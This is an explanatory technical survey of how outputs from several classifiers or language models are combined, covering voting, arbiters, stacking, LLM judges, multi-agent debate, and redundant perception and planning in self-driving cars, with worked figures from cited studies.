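Schapire's second classifier can't start learning until the first has finished. Chan and Stolfo, in *Toward Parallel and Distributed Learning by Meta-Learning* (1993), removed this dependence so they could train classifiers on many computers at once. They divided the training data into separate parts and trained one classifier on each. For each pair of classifiers, they combined their training data, ran both classifiers on it, and trained an arbiter on the examples on which they disagreed. The arbiter received the same input as the classifiers, without their answers, and its answer decided any dispute.

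With four parts, two arbiters each settle disputes within one pair of classifiers, and a third settles disputes between the pairs. With 64 parts, the same scheme needs 63 arbiters in six levels.

Chan and Stolfo tested two other versions. One also trained the arbiter on examples where both classifiers gave the same wrong answer, but it still accepted any answer they agreed on when classifying new inputs. The other could overrule an agreement. It used three arbiters, one trained on disputes, one on examples that both classifiers got right, and one on examples where they agreed on a wrong answer. If the classifiers agreed on a new input, the system compared their answer with the second arbiter's. If the two answers differed, it used the third arbiter's answer.

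Letting the arbiter overrule the classifiers brought no clear benefit. All three versions were about equally accurate, so Chan and Stolfo preferred the simplest, which needed the fewest examples. One likely reason is that an arbiter trained on inputs that the classifiers get right learns to answer as they do, and then repeats their mistakes.

They tested four learning methods on two biological data sets and compared the results with those of a single classifier trained on all the data. On protein structures, where that classifier was right little more than half the time, dividing the data barely reduced accuracy. On DNA sequences, where it was right more than 90% of the time, most methods lost about 10% of their accuracy when the data was divided into 64 parts of about 40 examples each. Simple voting did worse than the arbiters on the DNA data but better than most of them on the protein data.

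These results came from arbiters that learned from no more examples than a single classifier did. With twice as many examples, the largest loss on the DNA data fell below 5%. With no limit, the loss almost disappeared, and the largest arbiter training set held about 30% of all the data. Arbiters therefore made up for the loss caused by dividing the data but did not improve on a single classifier trained on all of it.

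Each pair's disagreements on the combined set also differed from those it would have in use. Each example in the set had already been used to train one of the two classifiers, which made that classifier more likely to be right about it. Neither classifier has this advantage on a new input.

### Referees

An arbiter can also predict which module to trust instead of answering the question itself. Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), in *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, trained a separate referee for each classifier. Each referee uses examples with known answers to learn which kinds of input its classifier handles reliably. For each new input, the referees rate how reliable their classifiers are, and the system uses the answer of the highest-rated classifier.

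For example, suppose one sign classifier is right in 80% of disputes by day and 20% at night, and the other is right in the rest. If half of the disputes arise at night, always following the same classifier settles 50% of them correctly. A referee that learned to follow the first by day and the second at night would settle 80% correctly. In the system with accuracy 0.81 + 0.18a, this would raise accuracy from 90% to 95.4%.

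With referees, the system can follow one classifier even when all the others disagree with it. Referees can't produce an answer that no classifier gave, so the system's error rate can't fall below the rate at which all the classifiers are wrong.

Ortega and colleagues found referees significantly more effective than several kinds of voting. Accuracy rose further when the referees also received the classifiers' intermediate results. An earlier version of the method, described in *Integrating multiple classifiers by finding their areas of expertise* (1996), was more accurate than both the best single classifier and a learned rule for combining the answers.

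### Stacking

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced stacking, in which the arbiter learns from the modules' outputs. In a common version, the designer divides the training data into ten parts, trains the modules on nine, and records their outputs on the tenth, repeating this until every part has been left out once. The designer then trains the arbiter on the recorded outputs and the correct answers, and retrains the modules on all the data.

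Leaving out part of the training data matters because some modules memorise their training examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example it has stored, is always right on examples it has seen. If the arbiter learned from those answers, it would follow this classifier every time.

Wolpert tested stacking on predicting how an English speaker pronounces a letter within a text. Each of the three modules received a different letter, so they were not redundant. The module given the letter to be pronounced was right on 69% of 2,189 test cases, the one given the letter before it on 23%, and the one given the letter after it on 25%. The arbiter received only their three guesses, looked for similar combinations in its training set, and was right on 88%. It could choose a sound that none of the modules had guessed, so the all-wrong rate did not limit its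 accuracy. A stacked arbiter can even overrule a unanimous answer if that answer is usually wrong in the training examples where those modules agree on it.

Ting and Witten, in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (1999), investigated what the arbiter should receive. They combined a decision tree, a simple probability-based classifier called naive Bayes, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The arbiter received either their answers or the probabilities they gave to each class. It calculated a score for every class c:

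score(c) = Σₖ (weight of module k for class c) × (probability that module k gives to c)

Training chose the weights that brought the scores closest to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and the class with the highest score became the final prediction. The table gives the error rates on the four largest of the ten data sets. For comparison, the third column shows the error rate of the single classifier that did best in cross-validation.

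| Data set | Examples | Best single classifier | Arbiter given answers | Arbiter given probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 3,177 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Age of shellfish | 4,177 | 40.1% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Pronunciation | 5,438 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| Coding | 20,000 | 25.0% | 23.2% | 20.7% |

When given probabilities, this arbiter beat the best single classifier on nine of the ten data sets and matched it on the tenth. The improvements were statistically significant on only four of the larger data sets, probably because more data allows more accurate estimates of how the modules behave.

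The arbiter's weights allow it to overrule a majority. On the DNA data, the weights for class 2 were 0.15 for the decision tree, 0.72 for naive Bayes and 0.12 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. For class 3 they were 0.08, 0.52 and 0.40. Suppose the tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier each give class 2 a probability of 0.2 and class 3 a probability of 0.8, while naive Bayes gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Class 2 then scores 0.70 and class 3 scores 0.44, so the arbiter chooses class 2 even though two of the three classifiers favour class 3.

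More flexible arbiters did worse. When Ting and Witten gave the same probabilities to a decision tree arbiter, it performed worse than the best single classifier on seven of the ten data sets. An arbiter with many possible rules needs many examples to learn which rules are reliable. Turkmen and colleagues also found this when they tried to learn a separate final answer for each pattern of 13 models' answers.

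The weighted arbiter, by contrast, uses the same weights for every input, so it must give the same answer for any two images that produce the same probabilities, even if one is a clear picture of a 20 sign and the other a blurred picture of a 70 sign. Wolpert noted that a designer can also give the arbiter the original input, which would let it tell such images apart but would require more training examples.

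## Does an arbiter that examines the evidence do better than a vote?

A voter receives only the modules' answers. If two of three sign classifiers output 70, the voter outputs 70, even if the picture clearly shows a 20. An arbiter that also receives the picture, the modules' reasons or the result of an outside check can choose the minority answer when the evidence supports it, but it can also overrule a correct majority.

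Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact formula for the balance:

gain over a vote = hR + βI − vL

Here v is the share of inputs on which the vote is right, h is the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one module is right, and β is the share on which every module is wrong. The arbiter gives the right answer on a fraction R of the inputs counted in h and a fraction I of those counted in β, and it changes a fraction L of the vote's right answers to wrong ones.

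### Reading chemical structures

Chauvin and Jager (2026), in *Debate, Not Voting*, tested an arbiter on 1,000 pictures of molecules from real documents. Three networks each turned every picture into a line of text describing the molecule, and an answer counted as right only if the whole structure matched. The networks were right on 42.4%, 43.4% and 46.0% of the molecules. A strict majority vote was right on 45.9%, no better than the best network, because the networks often gave three different answers. A plurality vote that followed the best network when all three differed was right on 52.7%.

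At least one network was right on 60.8% of the molecules. This share would have been about 82% if their errors had been independent, so the networks failed on the same molecules far more often than they would have by chance.

The arbiter is a language model used in four roles. In the first role, it describes the picture, and in the second, it uses chemistry software to compare each proposed structure with that description. In the third, it may propose a correction if it can name a specific defect, and in the fourth, it makes the decision. The system draws each corrected structure and discards it if the drawing doesn't match the original picture.

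Chauvin and Jager ran the arbiter once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and once with Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many molecules each got right, calculated from the published comparisons.

| | Molecules | Sonnet 4.6 right | Opus 4.8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote right | 527 | 500 | 493 |
| Vote wrong, at least one network right | 81 | 51 | 50 |
| All three networks wrong | 392 | 46 | 76 |
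| **Total** | **1,000** | **597** | **619** |

The arbiter beat the plurality vote by 7.0 points with Sonnet and 9.2 with Opus. For Opus, the formula breaks the gain into 5.0 points from recovered answers plus 7.6 from new ones, minus 3.4 from spoiled ones.

Both totals are close to the 608 molecules that at least one network got right. As Chen showed, a rule that picks one of the networks' answers can't get more than that number right, but this arbiter can write a structure that no network proposed. If one network reads a molecule's ring correctly and another reads its side chain correctly, the arbiter can combine the two. Opus did better than Sonnet only because it wrote more correct structures that no network had proposed. It was slightly worse at keeping and recovering the networks' correct answers. The difference between the two totals is small and may be partly due to chance, and the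 two models also ran with different sampling settings.

Writing new answers helped on molecules whose structures don't specify stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, and hurt on molecules whose structures do. On the 661 molecules without this information, Opus found 51 right answers that every network had missed and lost 25 that at least one network had found. On the 339 molecules with it, Opus found 25 and lost 40. Chauvin and Jager chose this division after seeing the overall result, so another experiment needs to confirm the difference.

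The study did not test how well the language model, Opus, reads the pictures without the three networks. In a smaller test on 300 molecules, removing any one network lowered Opus's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, which could be chance. Opus may therefore have been reading many of the pictures itself. If it could do as well alone, a designer would not need the networks. The system also never abstains. It got 38.1% of the molecules wrong, and nearly all of its wrong answers were valid chemical structures, so a user would have no warning of the errors.

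### A logic solver as tie-breaker

An arbiter can also use a different method from the modules. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) combined language models with a logic solver to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Language models tend to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, "all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

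Five classifiers, built from three language models with different prompts, vote on each argument. If they split 3–2, a language model translates the argument into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. It works only on the formulas, so the believability of the conclusion cannot influence it.

The classifiers split 3–2 on 76 of 960 arguments. The solver agreed with the majority on 46 of these and overruled it on 30. It was right in 19 of those 30 cases and wrong in 11, a net gain of eight answers that raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. This is weak evidence that the solver is more accurate than the majority on close votes. If the two were equally likely to be right when they differed, a result at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would occur about one time in five.

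The solver's logic was sound, but in all 11 wrong decisions a faulty translation made a valid argument look invalid. For example, the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but it was translated to mean that no humans are. The model that did nearly all the translating was also one of the voting models, so the arbiter was not fully independent of the modules.

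The solver alone was right on only 74.7% of all arguments. When Akinfaderin and Diallo also let it decide 4–1 splits, accuracy fell to 91.7%, lower than with the plain vote. The solver helped only when the vote was close. It never examined the errors on which all five classifiers agreed.

### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

Language models can write out their reasoning, which gives an arbiter something to check even without an outside tool. AgentAuditor, a method developed by Yang and colleagues, splits each model's solution into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, so solutions share a path until they diverge. At each fork, an auditor (another language model) sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the branch with better support. The auditor doesn't have to solve the whole problem or read every solution in full.

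The next table compares this method with three others on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gives the share of problems each method got right when the majority was right and when it was not.

| Method | Majority right | Majority wrong, another model right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
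| Auditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

At these rates, the judge would do worse than a vote unless there were about three recoverable problems for every two that the majority got right. The auditor needs only one recoverable problem for every 24 that the majority got right, because it rarely replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Across four tests and four ways of organising the models, the vote averaged 56.3% accuracy, the judge 55.8% and the auditor 59.5%. The auditor also used 45% fewer tokens than the judge. On GSM8K, its advantage over the vote was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model, which left the auditor fewer errors to correct.

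Training probably accounts for part of the auditor's success. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary language model may favour the branch with more supporters even if its reasoning is weaker, so they trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the right one was not always the more popular. The comparison with the judge does not separate the effect of this training from the effect of showing the auditor only the forks. Neither helps if all the models follow the same faulty reasoning, because the tree then has no fork to examine.

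### What can mislead a judge

A language model acting as arbiter may have learned the same misconceptions as the modules. It may then favour a module whose mistakes resemble its own, as the judges did in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

Written reasons can also mislead an arbiter, but they cannot affect a vote, which counts only the answers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that stylistic changes made by a language model led AI reviewers to give scientific papers significantly higher scores. When modules disagree, an arbiter could likewise choose a wrong answer because its explanation is better written.

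Good agreement with human judges does not rule out this bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human scores for 504 conference papers, using an agreement scale where 1 means identical scores. Agreement with the average of the human reviewers was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while agreement between one human reviewer and the others was 0.835. But a judge that gave every paper a middling score could also come close to the average without recognising good work. Claude's scores did contain some information about quality, since they would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time.

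A designer can test for this bias by rewording the modules' explanations without changing their content and counting how often the arbiter's decision changes.

### Does debate add anything to voting?

In a debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of such systems in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that most end with a vote. Researchers used voting by convention, not because they had compared it with the alternatives. When a debate system does better than a single model, the improvement could therefore come from the vote alone.

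*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by also taking a vote before the debate began. It used five copies of a model on seven tests. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
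| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting was more accurate than a single model, but debate then reduced the gain. With Qwen, the vote after five rounds of debate was less accurate than one model alone. Three rounds lowered Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic from 99% to 67%, but two rounds raised it on commonsense questions from 83.0% to 85.7%.

To explain why debate may not help, Choi and colleagues treat each model's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. When a model receives another's answer, it adds 1 to the weight of that answer. Suppose a model has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then receives five answers from models that are also right 60% of the time. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. A single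 debate can raise or lower this belief, but the average change is zero, which makes the belief what mathematicians call a martingale.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if it leaves each model's accuracy unchanged. If three independent models are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem. If they then debate until they always agree, but each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because it always matches each model's answer.

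The martingale result assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, which later papers question. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves the expected belief if models give more weight to confident answers and confident answers tend to be right more often. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes a similar argument for models trained to criticise one another's answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another theory by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a majority vote. These results do not contradict Choi and colleagues' theorem because they start from different assumptions.

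Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. They took right and wrong reasoning of equal length, removed every mention of the final answer, and showed it to a model that was answering the same question. Right reasoning moved both models further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning did. For these models, at least, the effect of debate depends on the reasoning as well as on the count of answers.

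In the main comparison, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% accuracy with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. Most of this gain came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. With OLMo3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. These results are evidence that debate can beat voting, but the average gains are small and uneven.

Debate can also eliminate right answers that an arbiter could have used. In a test with 300 questions and four variants of Qwen3-4B, the vote's accuracy rose from 72.3% before the debate to 76.3% after five rounds, while the share of questions on which at least one model was right fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. An arbiter choosing among the answers given before the debate could have scored up to 11.7 points higher than a vote on the same answers. After five rounds, an arbiter could not have improved on the vote,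 which was already right on every question that any model answered correctly.

Some of the apparent benefit of debate may also come from giving models a second attempt. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) reports that teams of ten copies of a model did better when each copy corrected its own answer alone than when the copies debated without guidance. A fair test of debate should therefore give the comparison models the same chance to revise.

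### Eight models reviewing the same papers

In scientific peer review, reviewers normally write independent reports before discussing them. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether panels of language models gain from the same process. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. The process continued through the authors' replies, a discussion and a final decision, and the researchers compared the panels with the human records.

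A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even combined, the models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

Discussion did not correct these shared errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but became no more consistent with human ratings. An editor who saw only the final ratings might mistake the closer agreement for stronger evidence.

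The shared errors also affected the arbiters. When nine models each made the final decision from AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers. With human reviews, this fell to 5.8%. Some of this difference is expected because the conference based its own decisions on those human reviews.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, discouraging conformity in the instructions, and pointing out missed weaknesses. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

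All of these figures measure the models against human judgement. If eight models recognised a good paper that the human reviewers had underrated, this would count as a shared error. This is plausible because King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they constructed. But even if the models are often right and the humans wrong, ratings that converge after discussion still contain fewer independent judgements than before.

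Human reviewers can lose independence in the same way if they consult the same model. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment can make the same mistakes and miss the same problems, and that giving it to only one of them may work better. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same conference paper have become more alike in both content and wording, although its comparisons don't show that language models caused the change.

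### When to collect the votes

A system should record every module's answer before the modules communicate, because it cannot recover independent answers once the modules have influenced one another. It can use these first answers to take a vote and to identify disputed inputs. The record also preserves correct minority answers that a discussion might eliminate.

The designer can then limit discussion to disputed inputs, which saves computing and protects most of the answers that were already right. Chauvin and Jager adopted such a rule after finding, during development, that overruling unanimous answers made results worse and never corrected an error. The rule doesn't correct unanimous errors, so the designer still needs to audit a sample of agreed answers.

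Modules that have different evidence may need to communicate before any of them can answer well. If one module has the camera image and another has the map, neither may be able to determine the speed limit alone. They can share the image and the map reading without sharing their conclusions, and then answer separately.

The arbiter should likewise examine the original input before it sees the modules' answers, and it should not see how many modules support each answer. Chauvin and Jager's first role partly does this, since it describes the picture before it is shown a preferred structure. An outside check, such as redrawing a molecule or running a program, is better still, as long as the step that prepares it does not repeat the modules' mistakes.

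To decide whether the arbiter is worth using, an engineer can run it and the vote on the same labelled inputs, then count how many wrong votes the arbiter corrects and how many right ones it overturns. An arbiter that corrects 30 and overturns 40 on 1,000 inputs lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

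## How are votes and arbiters used in vehicles and medical screening?

Modules in a vehicle output distances, outlines or steering plans, and two correct outputs usually differ a little. The modules also have little time, and giving no answer can be dangerous, since a car at 60 km/h travels more than 8 metres in half a second. In breast screening, there is time for a person to settle disagreements, but a wrong decision may go unnoticed for years.

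### Voting on numbers

A voter can treat two numbers as agreeing if they differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. Two numbers that both agree with a third may still disagree with each other. With a tolerance of 2 metres, an estimate of 21 metres agrees with both 19 and 23, but 19 and 23 disagree. The designer therefore has to decide whether such a trio counts as a majority.

A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but hides larger errors. Suppose two modules estimate the distance to the car ahead, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Their estimates differ by more than 2 metres in about 0.5% of comparisons. If they make ten comparisons a second and the errors change independently each time, a tolerance of 2 metres causes a false alarm about every 21 seconds, and a tolerance of 3 metres causes one about every 75 minutes. Modules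 that process their images a tenth of a second apart can also disagree because a car at motorway speed moves about 3 metres in that time.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes how, when a car compares different kinds of perception system, many harmless differences between them can trigger a switch to the fallback system and stop the vehicle.

A voter can avoid choosing a tolerance by outputting the median, the middle of three values. For readings of 19, 21 and 80 metres, the median is 21, while the average is 40. If only one module is faulty, the median is never further from the truth than the worse of the two correct readings, because it is either one of those readings or a value between them. The median does not protect against two faulty modules, and neither does a majority vote. On flight 888T, where two sensors froze at 3.8 and 4.2 degrees, the median would have stayed at 4.2 however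 far the true angle rose above that.

### Outlines of a railway track

When modules outline an object in an image, they can vote on each pixel separately. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested this with three networks that mark the track ahead of a train. The researchers trained them on photographs from the driver's position and tested them on 2,328 images from a line in Norway. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the correct outline by the total area the two covered together. A perfect outline scores 1, and the two better networks averaged about 0.95.

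The researchers compared two ways of combining the networks. One used the outline from the most confident network. That outline was the best of the three in 56.9% of images and the worst in just over 10%. In one dark tunnel, the chosen network found no track with a confidence of 1.0, while the other two each found part of it.

The other method marked a pixel as track if at least two of the three networks did. The result was better than all three individual outlines in 32% of images and better than the second-best in almost 85%. It was worse than all three in only 13 images, and never by more than 0.01. If one network misses a piece of track and another adds a false piece elsewhere, a pixel vote can correct both mistakes in the same image.

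Pixel voting can also fail when all the modules are nearly right. Suppose three networks each draw a distant rail as a line two pixels wide, but in slightly different places. If the lines don't overlap, no pixel gets two votes and the rail disappears from the result.

The researchers also used the overlap between the networks' outlines as a warning sign. They multiplied the confidence of the combined outline by the average overlap between pairs of networks. With a confidence of 0.9 and overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is below their threshold of 0.56, so the train would slow down or stop. They chose this threshold using the same images they used to report their results, so it may work less well on new ones. Most of the scenes were also simple, and the score does not measure the distance between the centres of the predicted and real tracks, which matters more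 for safety.

### Traffic signs and the cost of a mistake

Because some misreadings are much more dangerous than others, Gao and colleagues weighted each of their three sign classifiers by the harm its mistakes could cause. They scored a mistake that could lead to a serious accident as 10, a minor one as 1 and a harmless one as 0. A network's risk is its average score per image, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk. The most accurate network, EfficientNetB0, received a weight of 0.573, and the other two received 0.301 and 0.126. The table shows the results on about 6,300 images, the half of the test set that they had not used to set the weights.

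| Method | Accuracy | Severe mistakes | Minor mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did worse than the best network, perhaps partly because the system used the least accurate network's answer when all three disagreed. Weighted soft voting, which multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight before adding them up, did best, but it misclassified only about 17 fewer images than EfficientNetB0, including six fewer severe mistakes. Applying the same weights to the networks' chosen answers instead of their probabilities could not have helped, because one network had more than half of the total weight and would have won every vote.

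These weights reflect which networks make dangerous mistakes, but the vote still chooses the most probable sign. A designer could instead have the system choose the answer with the lowest expected harm. Suppose the combined probabilities are 0.55 for a 70 sign and 0.45 for a 20 sign, and that driving at 70 in a 20 zone is ten times as harmful as driving at 20 in a 70 zone. Choosing 70 has an expected harm of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, while choosing 20 has one of 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The car should therefore slow down to 20, even though 70 is more likely to be right.

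### Restarting the modules

A memory fault or a cyberattack can damage a network while the car is driving. If the damage builds up, a system that began with three good modules can lose its majority of good ones. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested a remedy that restarts one module at a time from a clean copy, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault.

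Researchers ran three versions of an object detector in a driving simulator and corrupted the networks' weights during each run. A module was damaged after 8 seconds on average, and each run lasted about 30 seconds. The car drove eight routes five times each, with and without regular restarts. It collided in 33 of the 40 runs without restarts and in none with a restart every 3 seconds. On one route, the researchers also tried longer intervals, and the car collided in one run out of five with restarts every 5 seconds, two with restarts every 7 seconds and three with restarts every 9 seconds.

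The experiment gives strong evidence that restarts help against this kind of damage. But 40 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. The simulation also favoured damaged modules for restarts, with a probability of two thirds, and a real car might not be able to detect which modules were damaged. Restarting can't correct a mistake that a network learned in training. The researchers assumed that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail.

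In a separate calculation based on traffic signs, two modules were more reliable than three, at 96.7% compared with 95.3%, when both systems had regular restarts. This is because two modules that disagree give no answer, and the calculation does not count a missing answer as an error. According to the published averages, each undamaged network is wrong on 6.3% of signs, and both networks in a pair are wrong on 2.8%, so exactly one is wrong on 7%. The pair therefore gives the right answer on only about 90% of signs, compared with 93.7% for a single network.

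Whether a missing answer is safe depends on what the car does next. In the simulation, it kept its speed, acceleration and steering unchanged. This may be safe for a moment on an empty road, but not if the car is approaching a pedestrian.

### Why averaging two safe plans can be unsafe

Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of the road. One module plans to pass it 2 metres to the left and another 2 metres to the right. Both plans are safe, but their average leads into the obstacle. If a third module fails to detect the obstacle and plans to drive straight on, the median of the three positions also leads into it.

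The same problem can arise with speed. If one plan stops before a junction and another crosses it quickly, averaging them could leave the car in the middle of the junction. A system with several driving plans should therefore choose one complete plan and check it, instead of mixing parts of several. Averaging is reasonable only if every position between the plans is also safe.

### Two sensors out of three

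A system can avoid comparing whole plans by having its modules vote on a yes-or-no question. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. In the paper's simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each have a separate processing channel. Each channel tracks nearby objects and requests emergency braking if one comes too close. The car brakes if at least two channels request it. Small differences in an object's estimated position matter only if they change a channel's request.

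This rule balances the risk of missing obstacles against the risk of braking needlessly. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, a car that braked whenever any one of three sensors requested it would brake unnecessarily about three times as often. Requiring all three to agree would prevent most needless braking, but a single sensor that missed a real obstacle would keep the car from braking for it.

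Werling and colleagues use another example to show how voting reduces the amount of testing. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A statistical estimate that allows for the small sample puts their failure rates at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

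Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three failure rates. Showing the same reliability by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and 1,000 encounters are too few to test that. If heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one of every 10,000 encounters, the system would fail about ten times as often as estimated. Yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a first assumption and recommend looking for shared causes of failure, even weak ones. Their example is rain, which shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and also lengthens its braking distance.

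Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, makes a similar argument for separating its cameras from its radar and lidar. It states that the whole system's probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. This again holds only if the subsystems fail independently.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote cannot choose among three different driving plans, such as Mobileye's example of turning left, turning right and going straight. Mobileye therefore gives the three systems different roles. The primary and the fallback each produce a plan, and the guardian checks whether the primary's plan is safe. The car follows the primary's plan if it is safe and the fallback's otherwise.

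For yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as calling a third module only when the first two disagree, so the result matches a majority vote. For driving plans, the guardian has an easier task than the other two because it only has to judge a plan, not produce one.

According to Driving Vision News, the scheme is meant to fail only if at least two subsystems fail. The table shows whether this holds, assuming the guardian can fail by accepting an unsafe plan or rejecting a safe one.

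| What fails | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The guardian rejects its plan, so the car follows the fallback | Safe |
| Guardian | The car follows the primary or the fallback, and both are safe | Safe |
| Fallback | The guardian accepts the primary's plan | Safe |
| Primary and guardian | If the guardian accepts the unsafe plan, the car follows it | Unsafe |
| Primary and fallback | The guardian rejects one unsafe plan and the car follows another | Unsafe |
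| Guardian and fallback | If the guardian rejects the safe plan, the car follows the unsafe fallback | Unsafe |

The scheme fails only if at least two of its parts fail, and any two can be enough. Whether a faulty guardian causes harm depends on the kind of mistake it makes. For example, if the primary's plan is unsafe and the guardian wrongly rejects everything, the car still follows the safe fallback.

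Let p and f be the probabilities that the primary's and the fallback's plans are unsafe. Let a be the share of unsafe plans that the guardian accepts, and r the share of safe plans that it rejects. If all these failures are independent, then:

P(car follows an unsafe plan) = pa + p(1 − a)f + (1 − p)rf

Suppose the primary's plan is unsafe once in 1,000 times and the fallback's once in 100, and the guardian accepts 5% of unsafe plans and rejects 1% of safe ones. The car then follows an unsafe plan about 1.6 times in 10,000, compared with 10 for the primary alone. If the guardian instead rejects 10% of safe plans, the rate rises to 10.6 in 10,000, slightly worse than with no guardian. An overcautious guardian can therefore make the car less safe, because it replaces safe plans with those of a weaker system.

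*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a voter that compares several AI perception models, with a simpler, non-AI system as a backup. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) covers the case in which the replacement plan also fails its check. The car first tries to continue its last manoeuvre, then a fail-safe plan, and finally an emergency stop. The system doesn't check the emergency stop because it has no further fallback.

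### Published designs and measured safety

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured how much safer a backup system makes a car by simulating the same car with and without it. The system checks the plans of a learned driving module and replaces those that would, for example, leave the road or hit another vehicle. It reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5% because the car drove more cautiously.

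The companies' own documents contain less evidence of this kind. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes how the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI system, which learns to drive directly from sensor data, in parallel with a conventional safety system. Kani reports that the car received the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme. This score covers crash protection and driver assistance for the whole car, so it doesn't show how much the second driving system contributes. Kani doesn't explain which system prevails when the two disagree, or how often they disagree.

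At an investor event in April 2019, Tesla engineer Pete Bannon said that the car's two chips each produce a driving plan and exchange them, and that the car acts if the plans agree. If both chips run the same networks on the same images, this comparison detects only hardware faults.

Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system is performing within the expected range on the road, but they give no accident or failure rates. Such rates would be the most direct evidence of safety, but they would not show how much was due to the vote rather than to better sensors, low speeds or careful testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a low failure rate is necessary but not sufficient, because a self-driving car must also avoid unreasonable risks.

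### When there is no trusted voter

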